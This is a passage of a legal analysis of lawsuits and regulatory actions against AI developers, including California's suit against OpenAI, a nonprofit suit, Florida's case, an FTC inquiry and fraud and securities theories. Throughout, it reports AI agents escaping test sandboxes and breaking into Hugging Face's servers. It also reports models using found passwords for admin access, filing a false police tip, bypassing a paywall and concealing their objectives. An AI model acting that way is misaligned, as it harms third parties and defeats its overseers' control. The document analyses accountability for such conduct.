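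Most of these are statements of present fact, which helps the state, but much will depend on the exact wording. A court can check a claim of "constant oversight", whereas "robust" is closer to a boast. According to OpenAI's own account of July, its monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and staff then let the run continue. If so, a claim that the company monitored its tests would be true, but a claim that the monitoring was enough to contain them would be false.

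Bonta and OpenAI also seem to differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. According to OpenAI's August account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, which was still three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous, robust monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Breaking an internal policy becomes deception when the company has published the policy and customers would reasonably think the company was following it.

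Bonta says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. His press release says "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire. It is unclear what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. The incidents could range from an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website to something like what happened in July. The dates matter just as much. If many of the losses came before July, OpenAI probably had reason to know that its assurances were wrong when it gave them. Later losses would be stronger evidence that the danger is continuing, which would help the nuisance claim.

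Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He served a subpoena on 30 September, and says the company answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, highlights the allegation that the company withheld details about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of.

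The suit has two causes of action, unfair competition and public nuisance. California wants an injunction, an order to abate (remove) the nuisance, disgorgement of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted each piece of marketing as a violation. The injunction probably matters most, since it could dictate how OpenAI runs its tests.

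Besides complaining that it was singled out, OpenAI says it has been open and has already acted. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas. Fixing a problem afterwards doesn't excuse an earlier deception, but it may persuade a judge that a sweeping injunction is unnecessary. No ruling in the case had been reported by the start of December.

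### What OpenAI had already agreed with California

OpenAI made one set of safety promises under regulatory pressure. It began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state. OpenAI therefore needed him not to oppose its October 2025 restructuring, which turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission). *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) lists three concessions OpenAI made in return: using charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritising safety and staying in California.

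Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes the agreement as binding and says it required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit side and can require safeguards or halt a release. On safety and security questions, the business's directors must consider the mission, not shareholders' returns.

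This agreement looks much more like a contract than the White House pledges do, because OpenAI got something definite in exchange. But it mainly settles who makes decisions about safety, and doesn't specify how strong a sandbox must be. A committee that reviewed and approved a leaky test environment might have done everything the agreement required. The power to halt a release would also have helped little in July, when the main model involved was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee's broader oversight of safety practices could have covered the tests, if anyone had brought them to its attention.

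The title page of Bonta's suit cites the UCL and the nuisance statute, so he doesn't appear to be suing for breach of the agreement. But he alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which is nearly the opposite of what the company agreed to in 2025.

### The three branches of the Unfair Competition Law

The UCL prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A plaintiff needs only one of the three.

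The *unlawful* branch borrows from other laws, so a business that breaks almost any statute or regulation also breaks the UCL. The state could borrow California's computer crime statute, or SB 53 if it can show that OpenAI violated its own framework. Breaking a purely voluntary commitment doesn't violate this branch, because there is no law to borrow, and courts have held that a breach of contract isn't enough by itself.

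The *unfair* branch can reach conduct that no other law forbids. California courts haven't settled on one test for consumer cases. Some weigh the conduct's harm against its usefulness, and some ask whether it offends a policy found in an existing law. Others use the FTC's test, which requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. On the July facts, a weighing test looks fairly good for the state, because Hugging Face had no say in the experiment and OpenAI could have kept most of the scientific benefit with better isolation. The FTC's test fits less well, since Hugging Face was not OpenAI's consumer in any ordinary sense. A developer could also reasonably object that it can't know in advance what such a loose standard requires.

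The name of the *fraudulent* branch is misleading, because the state doesn't need to prove intent, reliance or loss. It must show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, which is in practice the same as the deception test.

All three branches let a court act before a practice begins. In a complaint against the carmaker Hyundai, the California Attorney General invoked the power to stop anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. Private plaintiffs can also ask for an injunction, but since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

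### What a public nuisance is

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. The traditional examples are a blocked highway and a polluted river. California's Civil Code covers anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial, and it must be unreasonable, meaning that its harm outweighs the benefit of the conduct. The defendant must have created or helped create the condition.

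A state may ask a court to order a public nuisance removed, and usually doesn't need to show that the defendant lied. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in a way that differs from its effect on everyone else. Hugging Face could probably meet that condition, but an ordinary internet user couldn't.

Causation is the easiest part of California's claim, because OpenAI built the agents, chose the tests and ran the sandbox. Reasonableness is also less of an obstacle than it first appears. OpenAI can point to the enormous value of AI research, but the state is challenging poorly contained tests, so the relevant comparison is with the same research done under better containment.

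Proving interference with a public right is harder. Agents broke into the servers of particular organisations, and a break-in is normally a wrong against the owner. A burglar who robs 100 houses has wronged 100 owners, but hasn't obviously interfered with a right shared by the public. Bonta answers that the danger extends to any computer on the internet, and that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of defending themselves against "AI companies' unsafe experiments". A court could accept this by comparing the internet to a highway, though that would be a fairly big step.

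### Whether a risk can be a nuisance before it does harm

Courts sometimes act before harm occurs. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous waste landfill and remove the waste. The landfill had not yet injured anyone, but the evidence showed that serious harm was highly probable. One judge added that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe. That reasoning suits AI well, but a California judge doesn't have to follow it because it comes from a concurring opinion in another state.

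The modern cases on products are split, and nobody can get a confident prediction out of them.

The best precedent for California is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a state appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. They had to pay to find and remove the paint, including from houses where no child had yet fallen ill. The companies later settled for $305 million. Rhode Island's Supreme Court had thrown out a similar case in 2008. It held that a child's right not to be poisoned at home is a private right, however many children share it, and that the makers no longer controlled the paint when it caused harm.

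Opioid cases divided in much the same way. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance law to making, marketing and selling lawful products. The next year a federal judge in San Francisco held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for a nuisance because it had filled suspicious opioid prescriptions without properly checking them.

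Climate lawsuits also involve harm that is mostly in the future and has many causes. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a suit to cap power companies' emissions under federal nuisance law, because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2021, a federal appeals court rejected New York City's state-law claims against oil companies. But in 2023, Hawaii's Supreme Court let Honolulu's suit against oil companies proceed, largely because it interpreted the claims as concerning deceptive marketing rather than emissions themselves.

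Several objections that succeeded in these cases are weak in a case about a developer's internal tests. OpenAI never sold the prototype, so it can't rely on a rule that protects sales of lawful products. Unlike a paint company decades after the sale, it still controls the models and the sandbox and can fix the problem if a court orders it to. Rhode Island's objection about private rights remains serious.

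California can base its case on what happened in July, the similar attacks discovered since, and the 80 losses of control, and argue that the harm is likely to recur. A court that accepted this argument could order better containment without deciding whether AI might one day kill everyone.

### The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier development

Four nonprofits have asked for much more in a UCL suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative, Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen filed the suit on 12 November 2026, four days before California sued in the same court.

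Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack third parties, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Only the hacking is already clearly illegal. The claims against the other four depend on a court accepting that the practices are a public nuisance or violate another existing law.

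The nonprofits allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property. Their allegations closely follow the Civil Code's definition of a nuisance. Borrowing nuisance law through the UCL's unlawful branch may avoid the rule that a private person must have suffered a special injury, but it isn't certain that a court will allow this.

Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* comes from the companies. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". Altman's remark is old and came with a quip about great companies. Anthropic's share registration, as amended on 10 November,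 is better evidence. It states that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could underwrite, and companies write those documents knowing that investors can sue over them.

These quotations help show that the companies know about the danger, but they are weaker evidence of its probability. Amodei's 25% is a guess about the entire future of AI. A judge can't infer from it how likely any one company is to cause a catastrophe next year, or how much an order against five American defendants would reduce the risk. Predictions of extinction are the part of the case most open to the objection that the harm is speculative.

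The nonprofits' case is stronger when it relies on events that have already happened. Their examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents would support an order requiring better containment. An order to stop all frontier development would go far beyond what they justify, and California judges can decline to hear UCL claims that would require them to manage a complex area of economic policy.

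Standing, the right to bring the case, is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from planned work to deal with the threats. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can establish standing under the UCL by showing that it spent staff time or money responding to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as the spending wasn't just for the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court took a much stricter view of similar arguments in 2024, but its rule applies in federal court. The companies will probably argue that campaigning about AI is what these groups do anyway, and that argument has some force against an organisation called the Alliance for Secure AI.

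Bot Mutiny reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies didn't immediately respond. It found no ruling and no filed response as of 13 November.

### Florida's suit and its motion to stop new models

Florida sued first. On 1 June 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier filed a ten-count complaint in Highlands County against five OpenAI entities and Altman, seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four counts of deceptive and unfair practices, two each of negligence and product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Uthmeier, who had already opened a criminal inquiry, wants to hold Altman personally liable.

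In the June complaint, Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI had misrepresented what its systems could do, and that ChatGPT had aided mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted minors. OpenAI said it was adding more protections for minors, including age prediction and parental tools, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. At least eight other states are suing over similar harms, and these suits are mainly about released products.

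On 28 September Florida brought its case closer to training by asking for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing what the state called a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" without "third-party approved safety guardrails" (*Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, Slashdot, 2026, quoting Ars Technica). The injunction would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked outside servers and infiltrated government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge.

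A temporary injunction is an emergency measure, so Florida has to show that it is likely to win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm and that the order would serve the public interest. Florida may also need to amend its case, because it filed its complaint the month before the attack on Hugging Face, and claims about what ChatGPT tells teenagers don't naturally support an order about test sandboxes. OpenAI could add that a Florida state court has no authority to regulate research in San Francisco. The US Supreme Court took a narrow view of that kind of objection in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from out-of-state farms, but those rules governed what farmers could sell in California. Florida would be regulating research that may never produce anything for sale in Florida.

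OpenAI's response to the motion shows how a promise can create new legal risk. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had additional safeguards in place. California alleges that OpenAI announced a pause on 25 September, three days before the motion, and ended it on 1 October. These accounts may describe different pauses, or Reuters may have reused an older statement. If they describe the same pause, the obvious question for either state is which safeguards OpenAI added in those six days, though a short pause isn't evidence that it added none.

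In the only reported ruling, which is procedural, a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 14 September 2026). OpenAI had fought to keep the suit away from a state jury. The injunction motion was still pending in mid-November.

### The FTC inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC had opened it during the summer but confirmed it one day after the companies signed the White House accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

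On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Axios got these details from an anonymous source, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what happened in their tests. The same source said the agency also plans to compel top executives to answer questions.

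The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and no court has ruled on the inquiry. Even if the agency did find a violation, there might be no immediate fine, because it usually can't get civil penalties for a first breach of section 5. It instead obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for allegedly violating it. Such an order against an AI developer would make some of its voluntary commitments binding.

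### Free speech and federal preemption

Developers are likely to argue that the First Amendment protects their safety statements as part of a public debate about AI. The leading California case is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which an activist sued Nike over press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that these were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers. Misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. A blog post stating that OpenAI tests its agents under constant oversight fits the court's description of commercial speech well, but a court would probably treat Altman's predictions about superintelligence as opinion on a public question.

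Free speech is a more serious obstacle to the claims about what chatbots say. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech. OpenAI faces the same dispute in a private case over the Florida State University shooting, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. California's nuisance claim mostly avoids this problem, since breaking into a server isn't speech. The complete ban on developing models that the nonprofits want would raise it again, because courts have sometimes treated computer code as expression.

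Preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. It defeated some of the climate cases, but AI developers have a weaker argument because Congress has not passed a law governing frontier AI, and the FTC Act leaves room for state consumer protection law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but that order can't by itself displace a state's general law on deception or nuisance. Florida's case was sent back to state court, where a judge can still consider preemption as a defence. That defence would be much stronger if the new Congress set national rules for training and barred the states from adding their own.

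## Fraud on investors and customers

A developer can commit a deceptive practice by honest mistake, but it commits fraud only if someone meant to deceive. Fraud also carries heavier penalties. Wire fraud, the usual federal charge, is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and successful plaintiffs in civil fraud cases can often get punitive damages as well as compensation. The deception must also be aimed at money or property. A developer that endangers strangers without deceiving anyone therefore does not commit fraud, but one that lies to investors about its sandboxes may, even if no agent ever escapes.

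### What prosecutors and plaintiffs must prove

The most useful precedent on broken safety promises is *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016), a mortgage case decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. It lists the elements of wire fraud: a scheme to defraud, money or property as its object, and use of the wires to carry it out. Almost any email or web page satisfies the last element. The scheme must also involve a material falsehood, meaning one capable of influencing the decision it was aimed at.

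A half-truth can support a fraud claim. The trial judge in the case told the jury that a statement is misleading if it is "true as far as it goes" but leaves out what is needed to correct a false impression. A developer arguably makes such a statement if it tells a customer that it tests agents in isolated sandboxes but omits that agents escaped them twice last month.

Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone believed the lie or lost money, because the crime is the scheme to defraud. A civil plaintiff has to prove that they relied on the lie and suffered a loss as a result. To establish the speaker's state of mind in a civil case, the plaintiff can show either that the speaker knew the statement was false or that they were reckless about whether it was true.

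Direct evidence of a lie is rare. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for lawyers working on AI, notes that prosecutors can prove a state of mind through circumstantial evidence or through wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts. An executive who tells engineers to stop writing up sandbox failures before a funding round is in a much worse position than one who was never told about the failures. OpenAI's statement that its leaders didn't know about the agents' message board would therefore be a fairly good defence to a fraud charge, unless they had deliberately avoided finding out.

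### Why a broken promise usually isn't fraud

Countrywide, a mortgage lender, had contracts to sell "investment quality" loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. In 2007 it introduced a faster approval process called the High Speed Swim Lane, and many of the resulting loans were bad. The government presented evidence that three executives sold the loans despite warnings from employees and in internal quality reports. A jury found fraud, and the judge imposed penalties of $1.27 billion on the Countrywide companies and $1 million on one executive.

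The Second Circuit reversed the verdict even though it read the evidence in the government's favour. The only false statements the government had identified were promises in the contracts, and it hadn't tried to prove that anyone meant to break them when the parties signed. The executives might have broken the contracts deliberately, but a deliberate breach isn't fraud unless the person making the promise never intended to keep it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, every intentional breach of contract that involved an email could become a federal crime.

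The same rule about timing almost certainly applies to a safety framework, even though a framework isn't a contract, because the court derived the rule from the general principle that a speaker must intend to deceive when speaking. Suppose a developer promises in January to stop training any model that evades its monitoring. In June a model evades it, and the executives continue training because a rival is about to release something better. That could be extremely dangerous, and it could violate SB 53 if the promise is in the company's statutory framework, but it isn't fraud if the executives meant what they said in January.

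To prove that a developer never meant to keep its framework, a plaintiff would want evidence from before publication, such as:

- messages in which executives agreed that no test result would delay a launch;
- test results showing that a model in training had already crossed the threshold;
- budgets and staffing plans with nothing in them for the monitoring that the framework promised;
- private assurances to investors that contradict the public text.

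A very quick breach also helps prove fraud, although it isn't enough by itself. xAI released a model that exceeded its own limit for dishonesty a week after publishing that limit. The model was presumably almost finished when xAI published the limit, so someone there may already have known roughly how it would score. No public evidence shows whether anyone did, and xAI denies that the limit applied.

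Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause is a weaker basis for a fraud claim. Karnofsky's complaint about the old policy suggests that people at Anthropic took it seriously. Anthropic (2026) also announced the change openly and called the policy a "voluntary framework". By July it had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026). A customer who relied on one version as permanent would have trouble showing that the reliance was reasonable.

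Later statements are probably a better basis for a fraud claim than the original promise. The Second Circuit distinguished Countrywide's conduct from cases in which defendants had falsified bills or certificates to hide a breach. If a developer breaks its framework and then writes to customers that it remains in full compliance, the letter is a new false statement of present fact, whether or not the original promise was sincere. Some public assurances are too loosely worded to support such a claim. On a web page last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic describes how it is "meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments", wording that doesn't identify which commitments it claims to have met.

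The law is less clear if the developer says nothing. The court left open whether silence can be fraud when a party to a contract has a duty to disclose. A business customer can strengthen its position by writing a duty to report containment failures into the contract.

### Whose money the lie was meant to obtain

Two Supreme Court cases define the property requirement. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a Buffalo contractor had won a $750 million development project after insiders tailored the bidding criteria to suit his company. Prosecutors argued that he had deprived the buyer of information it needed to decide how to spend its money. The Court unanimously held that such information isn't property, so depriving someone of it isn't wire fraud.

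In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor won work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, which only passed paperwork along. The contractor argued that Pennsylvania had got the repairs it paid for, but the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that someone who uses a material lie to obtain a contract payment commits fraud even if they intend to give full value in return.

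Suppose a lab tells a bank that no test agent has ever left its sandboxes, knowing that several have, and the bank signs a $20 million contract for a coding agent. Under *Kousisis*, prosecutors can charge the lab with obtaining the $20 million by fraud even if the agent works perfectly. But *Ciminelli* bars them from basing the charge on the bank's loss of accurate information about the lab's safety.

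This matters when the lab tells the same lie to someone who pays it nothing, such as a journalist, an unpaid outside evaluator, or legislators considering a bill. Prosecutors would then have to connect the lie to money that the lab hoped to obtain from someone it deceived. Persuading a state not to regulate probably isn't enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) that an unissued state licence isn't property in the state's hands. Lying to a government agency can still be a crime under other laws.

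Materiality is the weak point in the bank example, as it is in a deceptive-practice case about training. The fraud case is much stronger if the bank's security questionnaire asked about containment, or the contract made containment a condition. *Kousisis* didn't settle how important a lie has to be. The parties had not disputed materiality, and several justices wrote separately, partly about how strict that requirement should be.

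### When safety claims mislead investors

Investors usually have more money at stake than customers, and securities law gives them extra ways to sue. Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, covers private funding rounds as well as public trading. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public.

| Claim | Who brings it | State of mind | Reliance and loss |
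|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | Federal prosecutors | Intent to defraud | Neither needed |
| Civil fraud | The person deceived | Knowledge or recklessness, plus intent that others rely on the lie | Both needed |
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Investors need both, though courts often presume reliance when shares trade publicly; the SEC needs neither |
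| Section 11 | Buyers of the registered shares | None for the company; directors and underwriters can show that they investigated properly | Reliance usually not needed; damages depend on a fall in value |

Section 11 is the most dangerous of these for a newly listed developer. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood about safety, the company can be liable even if everyone who worked on the document believed the claim was true.

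Vague praise is generally as safe under these laws as under consumer protection law. But Massey Energy, a coal company, publicised an accident rate that it said was better than the industry's. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misrepresented its safety record. A federal judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

The SEC reached a similar result in 2022 with Boeing, which paid $200 million without admitting wrongdoing. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing had assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it had already identified a safety problem in the flight-control software. A developer that publishes a rate of sandbox escapes, or calls a model safe after its own staff have found a serious flaw, is in a comparable position.

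Statements of opinion can sometimes lead to liability. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The Supreme Court held that an opinion can be false if the speaker doesn't hold it or if it includes a false fact. An honest opinion can also mislead if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to be told. If a developer writes "we believe our test environments are adequately isolated" the week after its security team reported that they weren't, investors have a decent claim. One junior engineer's disagreement probably wouldn't be enough, since reasonable investors know that companies weigh conflicting views.

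A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed, although it had discovered a bug that exposed users' private data. A federal appeals court revived the investors' case in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for warning that others might misuse its users' data when it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, already had. A developer takes the same risk if it warns that its agents "could" reach outside systems after they have already done so.

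A 1995 law gives listed companies a safe harbour from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they add meaningful warnings or if the plaintiff can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, companies that don't yet file public reports, or actions by the SEC. It also doesn't protect statements of present fact, such as "we monitor every test run". A company going public can still use a similar defence that courts developed before 1995, arguing that its specific warnings made its predictions too uncertain to mislead anyone.

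### What Anthropic told investors

About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's registration statement, filed on 26 October 2026, describe risks. Anthropic said that AI could pose catastrophic or existential dangers, and that there are concerns about this inside the company. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

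The wording of Anthropic's SEC filing mostly avoids the mistake that Alphabet and Facebook made, which was to describe risks as hypothetical when they had already occurred. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", so an investor could hardly claim to have thought that this had never happened.

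Whether other passages are misleading depends on what Anthropic knew. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If its researchers had already measured such a decline, "may" would be misleading. The filing also warned that misaligned behaviour in internal use could undermine safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into future models, which would likewise be misleading if Anthropic knew this had already happened.

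A plaintiff would also ask whether the four disclosed cases gave a fair picture. Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation on 18 July, and the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund cites a report that Claude bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Neither incident appears to have been a cybersecurity test. An accurate disclosure about tests could still mislead if Anthropic knew of a wider pattern and omitted it from the filing.

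The claims about Anthropic's commitment to safety are much harder to attack. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its status as a public benefit corporation is "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. It also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its board. These statements describe purpose and structure, without promising to pause training or maintain a particular safeguard. The filing also warns that the models' capabilities might advance faster than the company's ability to develop safety measures.

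In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic is still "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and that the founders, with the employees' support, can overrule the trust. He may well be right about the tone, but his criticism would make a weak fraud claim. The filing discloses the founders' voting power, and investors also had Amodei's public estimates of the chance of disaster, which were blunter than the prospectus.

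This candid disclosure protects Anthropic from fraud claims by its shareholders, but it does not make the company's tests safer. Securities law mostly requires a company to describe a danger accurately, and a company that does can keep selling shares without reducing the danger.

### Investor suits so far

No investor appears to have sued a frontier developer for misrepresenting the safety of its models. Shareholder suits and prosecutions over AI have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what it can do. Apple's shareholders sued in 2025 over the company's statements about how soon it would add advanced AI features to its assistant Siri. The same year, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers in the Philippines were making by hand.

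States have sued AI companies over their safety claims. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and affiliated companies for allegedly misleading consumers about the safeguards against sexual images in the chatbot Grok (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The company replied that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked hard to get around its protections. In its suit against OpenAI, Florida will have to prove more about the company's state of mind for the fraud count than for the deceptive-practice counts.

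A lack of losses probably explains the lack of investor suits. Until recently several of the leading developers were private, and their investors did extremely well. Google and Meta have been listed for years, but their shareholders have a loss to claim only if news about a model's safety lowers the share price. Anthropic's shareholders can now sue under section 11, but damages can't exceed the amount by which the shares fall below the offering price. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives that price as $83. Fortune put the shares about 45% above it on 4 December, so anyone still holding them had no loss to recover.

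Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the base offering. If an undisclosed safety failure cut the share price to half the offering price, investors could claim tens of billions of dollars, far more than the penalties under SB 53.

### Theranos and the limits of fraud

The case of Theranos, a blood-testing company, shows whom fraud law protects. The company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, raised hundreds of millions of dollars by claiming that its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. Many of the tests were unreliable, and some patients got alarming but wrong results.

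In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against them. It acquitted her of all four charges related to patients and couldn't agree on three other investor charges. One juror later explained that Holmes had seemed a step removed from the patients but had dealt with investors herself. The judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

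Six months later another jury did convict her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, on all 12 counts, including those involving patients. He had overseen the laboratory, which made it easier to connect him with what patients were told.

The patient charges were also about money. Prosecutors argued that Theranos had cheated patients out of what they paid for unreliable tests, without having to prove that a wrong result had injured anyone. In 2020 the judge dismissed the parts of the case that treated doctors and non-paying patients as victims, because they hadn't lost any money or property. A patient whose insurer paid therefore didn't count as a victim of the fraud, even after a frightening false diagnosis. In 2017 Arizona recovered $4.65 million for Theranos customers under its consumer protection law, which didn't require it to show that each customer had suffered a medical injury.

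Hugging Face would have had an even weaker fraud claim than those patients. As far as anyone knows, it hadn't bought anything from OpenAI in reliance on a promise about sandboxes, and the agents broke into its servers without OpenAI telling it anything. If OpenAI had lied about containment to raise money, its investors could have sued for fraud over the July incident, but Hugging Face would have needed a different claim.

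## False certification of safety

A false certification is a false statement that a product or process meets a stated requirement, made to someone entitled to rely on it. The recipient is usually an agency that must approve the product or a customer whose contract makes the requirement a condition. Fraud law protects people whom a lie was meant to deprive of money, while other laws punish a lie about safety because of who received it.

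A false certification is a false claim to have met a stated requirement. For example, a developer could write that "every test in September met the isolation terms in section 4 of our contract". If section 4 barred internet access and two test agents had it that month, the sentence would be false when the developer wrote it, and a court could establish this by comparing section 4 with the logs. An unkept promise to isolate test agents isn't a false certification, and neither is a boast about rigorous testing, because neither is a claim to have met a stated requirement.

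### Which AI documents are certifications

Developers publish a lot about safety, but few of these documents certify anything.

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its tests and their results. Most of it is information for the general public. Some statements come closer to certification, such as a finding that the model stayed below a danger threshold, but the developer set that threshold in its own framework, and ordinary readers have no special right to rely on the finding. A false system card can still be a deceptive practice, and it is more serious if the developer sends it to an agency or attaches it to a bid for a government contract.

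A statement of compliance with a safety framework may count as a certification, depending on whether the law requires the developer to follow the framework. If the framework is purely voluntary, the statement is much like a system card. If SB 53 or a similar law requires the developer to follow it, that law's ban on false safety statements covers a false claim of compliance.

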